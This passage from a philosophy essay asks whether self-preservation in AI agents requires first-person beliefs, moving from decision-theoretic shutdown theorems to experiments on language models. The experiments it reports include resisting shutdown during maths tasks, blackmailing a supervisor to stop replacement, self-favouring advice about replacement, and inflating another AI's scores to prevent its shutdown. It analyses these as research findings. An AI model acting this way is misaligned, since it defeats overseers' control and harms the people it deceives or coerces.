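An MDP therefore leaves out far more than first-person attitudes. If their absence from the model showed that self-preservation doesn't need them, the same reasoning would show that it doesn't need beliefs about batteries or any desire to achieve a goal. Someone could accept all of this, but it gives no reason to single out first-person attitudes as the ones an agent can do without.

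It also casts doubt on the fourth premise. The robot with the timer avoids shutdown, but instrumental self-preservation means keeping oneself running *because* this serves some other goal. To see whether the robot does that, suppose it gets a battery that never runs down. Searching every hour would now be best, as in the model without an off state. Someone who had been waiting for the sake of the cans would start searching, but the timer would still make the robot wait for nine hours.

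In the mathematics, the "because" lies in the relation between problems and policies, not in any single policy. If we change the battery or the rewards and recalculate, the best policy changes too. In the timer's case, a person has to recalculate. For Turner and Tadepalli's trained agents, the training process makes the policy depend on the goal. A robot that noticed the new battery and changed its own plan would have this sensitivity itself, and it would need something like a belief about batteries. The two readings disagree about whether it would also need to think of the battery as its own.

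The fourth premise is therefore true only on a weak interpretation of "instrumental self-preservation". If the term just means behaviour that keeps the machine running, the conclusion is correct, but the vacuum cleaner example already showed that without a theorem. If it means keeping oneself running for a reason, an MDP doesn't contain it. Robbie the Robot supports the "not needed" reading better than any of the theorems do, because it hides from the technician for the sake of the books and can revise its route when the world changes. The dispute is then about whether Robbie's label R and its wiring together amount to a first-person attitude, and the theorems are no evidence either way.

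### The case for the "assumed" reading

The opposing argument also starts from the missing self:

1. The modeller settles which actions belong to the agent and which event ends it.
2. An agent without this help would have to represent these facts about itself.
3. So the results presuppose de se attitudes.

The first premise is right, but the second is too strong, because wiring or training can produce self-preservation without first-person attitudes. Suppose engineers train a delivery robot in a simulator where people in orange jackets sometimes switch it off. The robot might learn to roll away from orange jackets. Because its camera and wheels are on the same body, this policy protects that body without representing whose power is at stake, and it would be overrepresentation to insist that the robot must represent this.

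But the policy works only against dangers that look like those in training. If the office starts switching robots off over the network and announces each shutdown by email, avoiding the jacket won't help. The robot has to connect a number in an email with its own operation. Engineers could build that connection too, but they can't anticipate every way news of a shutdown might arrive. So the second premise becomes more plausible as an agent has to deal with a wider range of situations.

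*What Capable Agents Must Know*, a post about a 2026 paper of the same name, offers some support for this. It reports a proof that agents which make good decisions under uncertainty must have world models and a memory that works like belief. If so, a capable agent that wasn't sure which body it controlled would presumably have to track the possibilities, as the controller in the basement did with its hidden variable.

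The result doesn't fully establish the second premise, because a world model could represent the agent with an ordinary self-label. *What Capable Agents Must Know* also stresses that nobody has proved the further step to first-person subjective experience. The "assumed" argument needs a different step, since the controller could find out which robot it drives whether or not it experienced anything.

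Even where the second premise holds, the conclusion doesn't follow. When the modeller assumes that "roll aside" moves robot 7, the assumption is about the robot's wheels, not its attitudes. Similarly, a structural engineer who assumes that a bridge's bolts are tight doesn't presuppose that the bridge believes they are. At most, it follows that the modeller takes for granted some facts that a robot might sometimes need a de se attitude to find out, and the "assumed" reading is correct if it claims only this.

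### Could the results favour either reading?

Both arguments fail in their strong forms, and there is a good argument that the results are neutral on the question. Two robots could follow the same policy in the same corridor. In one, a sensor drives the wheels directly. The other reads the maintenance schedule, works out "I am robot 7", and gets out of the way. If a modeller describes both as MDPs with the same states, actions and transitions, every theorem about one model is also true of the other. We therefore can't use such a theorem to determine whether the second robot needed to think "I am robot 7". Similarly, the graph of the white door didn't show whether the robot was protecting itself or its brush.

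A supporter of the "not needed" reading could reply that a good explanation shouldn't include anything it doesn't need. If Turner and colleagues can explain, without mentioning de se attitudes, why so many different agents would stay on, then perhaps we should drop those attitudes from the explanation.

This reply conflates why staying on is the best move for both robots with how either robot makes that move. The theorems explain only the first. Thorstad uses a similar distinction against the theorems when he argues that the number of harmful outcomes an agent could bring about doesn't figure in its psychology in a way that would move it towards harm. His concern is whether such counts predict bad behaviour. But if the counts aren't facts about an agent's psychology, we also can't use them to work out which psychological states it could do without.

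The results are neutral between the readings, but a theory that described how agents form plans could favour one of them. Thornley's theorem already comes closer to such a theory than an MDP does, because its agents have beliefs and predict their own choices. But it leaves out the possibility that an agent might be wrong about which predicted choices are its own.

### A belief without a desire

Someone can accept that the theorems are neutral and still take a more definite view about agents. On one such view, an agent can preserve itself for the sake of a goal without a de se desire, but it needs a de se belief, or something with the same function, wherever its self-location isn't fixed.

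In online discussions of AI safety, people sometimes support the first half of this view by arguing that self-models have little to do with power-seeking. They say instrumental convergence is about agents that care about the state of the world in the distant future, and such agents needn't care about themselves. An agent that wants there to be lots of paperclips will protect the computers it runs on if and only if this is likely to lead to more paperclips, whether or not it regards those computers as part of itself. People don't protect everything they regard as part of themselves either; they willingly clip their toenails, for example.

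This is convincing as a point about desires. Chin agrees to the extent of denying that a survival instinct explains why recent AI agents resist deactivation. It doesn't follow that the agent can do without a belief about itself, though in some cases it can. Suppose the paperclip agent learns that technicians will wipe computer 3 tonight, and that the program on computer 3 makes most of the world's paperclips. If it can save that program by locking the server room, it doesn't need to know that it *is* that program.

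Now suppose the technicians will spare computer 3 if the program on it stops using so much memory. An agent that doesn't know where it is running may send computer 3 a warning and keep using as much memory as before. Perry made the same kind of mistake when he searched the supermarket for the shopper with the torn sack of sugar, not realizing it was him. The agent's desire for paperclips doesn't have to change, but it has to connect "computer 3" with the memory it controls. If an engineer has already built that connection, the agent may not need a de se belief. Otherwise, it has to discover that it is the program running on computer 3.

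*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a similar requirement for deceptive alignment, a more complicated case in which a system with bad goals behaves well under oversight so that it can gain power later. According to the paper, such a system needs "self-locating knowledge" to understand and act on its actual situation. Its goal could be as impersonal as making paperclips, but knowing that overseers watch a certain model on certain days won't help it unless it can tell whether they are watching it now.

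The phrase "something that does the same job" allows for disagreement about what such knowledge consists of. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) sides with Perry against Cappelen and Dever on this.

The phrase could also make the view empty. If whatever makes a robot move counts as doing the job, then every robot that moves has a state that does the job. To avoid this, we could require that the agent can be wrong about which machine is involved, and that the state could become false if someone copied it into another machine.

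| State | Can it be wrong about which machine is involved? | Could copying make it false? |
|---|---|---|
| The vacuum cleaner's drop signal | No, only about whether there is a drop | Yes |
| The schedule entry "robot 7 goes off at eleven" | Yes, if the schedule has the wrong number | No |
| The controller's finding that "the output moves A" | Yes | Yes |

Only the controller's finding passes both tests, and it contains neither a name nor an "I". Given these tests, somebody could show that the view is false by building a machine that doesn't start with a fixed location but reliably gets itself out of danger using only information that would be equally true in any other machine. The two controllers with labelled hardware aren't a clear example, because the labels arguably fix which controller drives which robot. If labels don't count as fixing self-location, however, the controllers are a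 counterexample.

The same kind of belief matters when an agent accepts shutdown. Thorstad compares a well-behaved agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds in the street but drops it when he asks. He argues that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so many agents would prefer to comply once they had received one. Whether or not he is right about this, his argument assumes that the agent knows the request is meant for it. Suppose robot 7 reads "Robot 7 must shut down at once, because its battery is about to catch fire", but doesn't know that it is robot 7. It may believe the message and want to prevent the fire, yet keep running while it searches the building for a robot to switch off.

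## Do language models that resist shutdown act on thoughts about themselves?

If the message about the fire had said "you must shut down at once" and had gone only to robot 7, the robot would not have needed to work out which machine it meant. Language models usually get their instructions in this form. A prompt, which is the text that an operator or user gives the model, says "you are an assistant" or "your machine will shut down", and the model's replies contain "I". Words like these largely determine which agent is meant when a language model is used, whereas in an MDP the action set determines this.

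A model's words about its own existence do not prove that it thinks about itself. Lawfare describes a test in which GPT-4.5 began its private reasoning with "Given the explicit imminent threat of termination to my existence" and then drafted an extortion email. Lawfare compares this with what a human extortionist might say, but does not claim that the model has "true" intentions.

The word "I" is weak evidence of a de se attitude, because these models learn from human writing, and people under threat write about their own existence. A sentence like "I am the system they will replace" can be wrong about which system is involved, and it could become false if someone pasted it into another system's transcript. By those tests, it resembles the controller's finding about its output. But so does "I am the murderer" when a novelist writes it for a character, and that sentence doesn't guide the novelist's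 actions as a belief about themselves would. The test should therefore be whether the sentence guides what its producer does. The word "you" in a prompt is no better as evidence, since it shows only what somebody told the model.

Experiments that vary which system would be shut down, or what would be lost as a result, are more informative. Most of them provide evidence about de se desires, such as wanting oneself to keep running, rather than de se beliefs.

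### Unfinished maths problems

The AI safety organisation Palisade Research ran one of the best-known tests. As Thorstad describes it, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. The strictest wording, which gave shutdown priority over every other instruction, brought Grok 4's rate down to 2 per cent.

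Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports instead that Grok 4's resistance to shutdown rose under strict wording, from 93 to 97 per cent. Where the instruction was placed may explain the difference, because Palisade tried it both in the user's message and in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions.

An agent that only wanted the problems solved would resist shutdown, and so would an agent that wanted itself to keep running, so resistance in the basic design doesn't show which kind of agent is acting. The first agent wouldn't need to know that it was the one solving the problems. It could act on the belief that nobody will submit the answers if this computer is switched off, just as the delivery robot closed the corridor door for the sake of the coffee.

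Palisade also varied how final the shutdown would be. According to TRT World, which cites the *Guardian*, models resisted more often when told "you will never run again". Any shutdown interrupts the problems, but a model that might run again could finish them later. A permanent shutdown is therefore worse for the task, so the extra resistance need not come from a wish to survive.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* separates the two explanations better. Its researchers rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's very next step was to ask for the next problem and so trigger the shutdown:

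| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the problems | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will wipe the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| No priority statement, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

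The last row is the most useful because an agent that cares only about the problems has no reason to resist once it has submitted its answers, while an agent that wants to keep running has as much reason as before. Gemini complied every time, as did o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. In the version without a warning, Gemini often tried to submit its answers early or save its results, which would help with the task but not keep it running.

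These results count against a strong wish to survive, but any clear instruction could override a weak one. Google DeepMind's researchers accept this and conclude that the test is too noisy to measure a mild preference. The models may also not have taken the threat seriously. In a third of the non-compliant runs without a warning, Gemini's reasoning mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. With a warning, fewer runs were non-compliant, but that share rose to 89 per cent.

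A reader of the post objected that ambiguous instructions don't explain the resistance. The reader argued that the model sees that preventing shutdown would help with its goal, but gives more weight to an explicit order. That would be instrumental self-preservation in the usual sense, and it is compatible with the data. Palisade prefers a similar explanation, reported by Live Science, that training by trial and error may teach some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions. None of these explanations requires the model to want anything for itself.

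### A successor with the same goals

Anthropic's blackmail experiments are closer to the example of robot 7's maintenance schedule. In the version Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the system down at five o'clock. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. To do this, it had to connect the system in the emails with the "you" in its instructions.

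The news report *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail* gives blackmail rates of 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4, 95 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 79 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports that a threat to the model, such as a plan to replace it, was enough to produce harmful behaviour, and so was a conflict between the model's goals and the company's direction.

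Anthropic also tested a version in which the replacement had the same goals as the current model. An agent with only impersonal goals should accept such a successor if it expects the successor to be as capable, whereas an agent that wants to keep running would still have a reason to resist. Models still resorted to blackmail in this version, but less often. The drop suggests that goals explain part of the behaviour, and the remaining blackmail is some evidence for a self-directed motive. That evidence is not strong, because a model might doubt the emails' description of its successor, or might continue the story as a typical thriller would.

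Later work makes the self-directed explanation less plausible. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that a Google DeepMind team traced most such findings to prompts that stressed how important the goal was. Without that language, scheming for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a small forum study, reran Anthropic's scenarios and found no harmful behaviour from Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.0 Pro did worst, and in its reasoning it treated the scenarios as puzzles. A clear ranking of goals lowered the rate of harm, while plain warnings did little. The study had only ten runs for each combination of model, scenario and goal, and Claude usually identified the situation as a test in its reasoning.

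### Changing who "you" are

A role swap can change which system the model is supposed to be without changing anything else about the task. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models the test scores of two systems, one in use and one that might replace it, and asked whether to switch. The replacement was better on average, by up to five percentage points. In one run they told the model that it was the system in use, and in another that it was the replacement.

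The researchers counted how often a model advised keeping the old system when it had the old system's role, but advised switching when it had the new one's. They call this the self-preservation rate. Across 1,000 scenarios, it was above 40 per cent for 13 of 23 models, and it varied widely:

| Model | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.9% |
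| GPT-5.2-Chat | 61.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast (non-reasoning) | 77.7% |

An agent that wanted only the best system for the company would give the same advice in both roles, whatever it thought about the cost of switching, while one that wanted to keep itself running would reverse its advice. The reversals therefore count against the purely impersonal explanation, at least for the models with high rates. These models often cited integration risks and switching costs that the prompt hadn't mentioned when they played the old system, but dismissed the same costs in the other role.

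But a model may simply argue for whichever system the prompt casts it as, just as a barrister would reverse her advice if she changed clients, without needing to care which side survives. Migliarini and colleagues included a neutral role, in which the model judges two systems and neither is "you". Models cast as the replacement mostly agreed with the neutral verdict, but the most biased models disagreed with it when cast as the old system. The researchers conclude that resistance to being replaced drives the effect more than self-promotion does. The models could still be arguing for their assigned role, though, because the replacement always has the better average score, so an advocate for it will often agree with a fair judge.

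The neutral role is also a version of Perry's substitution test, since it replaces "you" with descriptions of two other systems. As in Perry's supermarket case, the pronoun affects what happens. But the experimenters can assign "you" to either system and the model's advice changes accordingly, whereas Perry could not have become someone else by reading a different sentence. This suggests that the word controls which part the model plays, possibly without giving the model a belief about the program that is actually running.

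The experimenters also tried calling the new system a fine-tuned version of the old one. In one Qwen model, this lowered the rate from 76.6 to 67.9 per cent. In the version of that model that reasons before answering, the rate fell from 33.2 to 16.7 per cent, although repeated runs without the added sentence already varied by about 15 points. Mentioning a competitor raised both rates by about 5 points. An agent concerned about itself might regard a fine-tuned successor as itself and so mind being replaced less. But an agent concerned only about the company might expect a fine-tuned version to be easier to install, so either concern could explain a lower rate.

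A low rate doesn't prove impartiality either. When Migliarini and colleagues used real models' names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement in at least half of the trials with nearly every challenger, including some with lower scores. It may have been deferring instead of weighing the evidence. The researchers say their measure captures the choices models make under constraint, not the motives behind them.

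### Whose shutdown?

The most direct comparison is between a model's own shutdown and another system's. Yujin Potter and colleagues asked seven models to assess another AI system or manage its files in a fictional company, where doing the job faithfully would lead to that system's shutdown. Kahn reports that all seven sometimes protected the other system without being asked, for instance by inflating its scores. When the other system was a peer it had worked well with, Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown in 99.7 per cent of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, and called the shutdown "unethical".

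An impersonal goal, such as that useful systems keep running, would explain why the model protected its peer. The narrower goal of doing its assigned job doesn't explain it, because protecting the peer meant doing the job badly. A desire for its own survival doesn't explain it either, because the model itself was in no danger.

The presence of a peer also changed what models did about their own shutdown. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found the same pattern as Potter's team:

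| Model | Resisted own shutdown, no peer | Resisted own shutdown, with a peer | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 43% | Yang |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2% | 83% | Yang |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 31% | Potter and colleagues |

If these models had a strong desire to keep running for their own sake, it should have shown up without a peer too. One possible explanation comes from Potter's study, where Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it shut down, its peer would "lose its partner". Taken at face value, this is self-preservation for the peer's benefit. It fits the view that an agent can preserve itself with a belief about itself but no desire for its own survival. However, the reasoning may not be the real cause, and Dawn Song, who led the research, says her team doesn't know why the models behave this way. Possibilities the team lists include role-play, patterns in the training data, too broad a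 notion of harm, and a real motive to preserve.

An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, narrows these down a little. It tested four models with the AI peer replaced by a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept the relationship history the same. The models did not protect the human significantly more or less than the AI peer. So the behaviour doesn't seem to come from loyalty to other AI systems in particular, and the replication suggests that models may attribute too much moral standing to others in general. With 50 runs per condition, it could confirm the direction of Potter's effects but not their size. Its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points, and Potter's team also got different figures when they reran that model.

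If a model protected itself and others equally when the loss to the task was the same, that would suggest it was pursuing a goal that doesn't single it out. If it protected itself more, a self-directed motive would be more likely. In these studies, models seem to have protected peers more than themselves. Models without a peer hardly resisted their own shutdown, while some went to great lengths to prevent a peer's. But training could produce a gap in either direction. Migliarini and colleagues argue that safety training may teach models to deny any wish to survive. Such training may do less to discourage them from protecting others. Human writing also has many people who put a friend's life before their own. *I'm sorry HAL, I can't say that* (2026), a summary of Potter's study, mentions the possibility that models absorb human instincts about loyalty as well as survival.

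Even a model that protected only its peers might have de se beliefs. A person who sacrifices herself to save a colleague still knows which of them she is. To test for such a belief, an experimenter would have to leave "you" out of the prompt and let the model work out which system it is, as robot 7 must when it reads the schedule. The prompt could announce the shutdown of "system 7", and the files could contain evidence that the model is system 7. In other runs, the evidence would show that system 7 is a different machine doing the same work, so that shutting it down would harm the task just as much. A model that behaved differently once it had found out which system it was would be using information about itself, whether or not it ever wrote "I".
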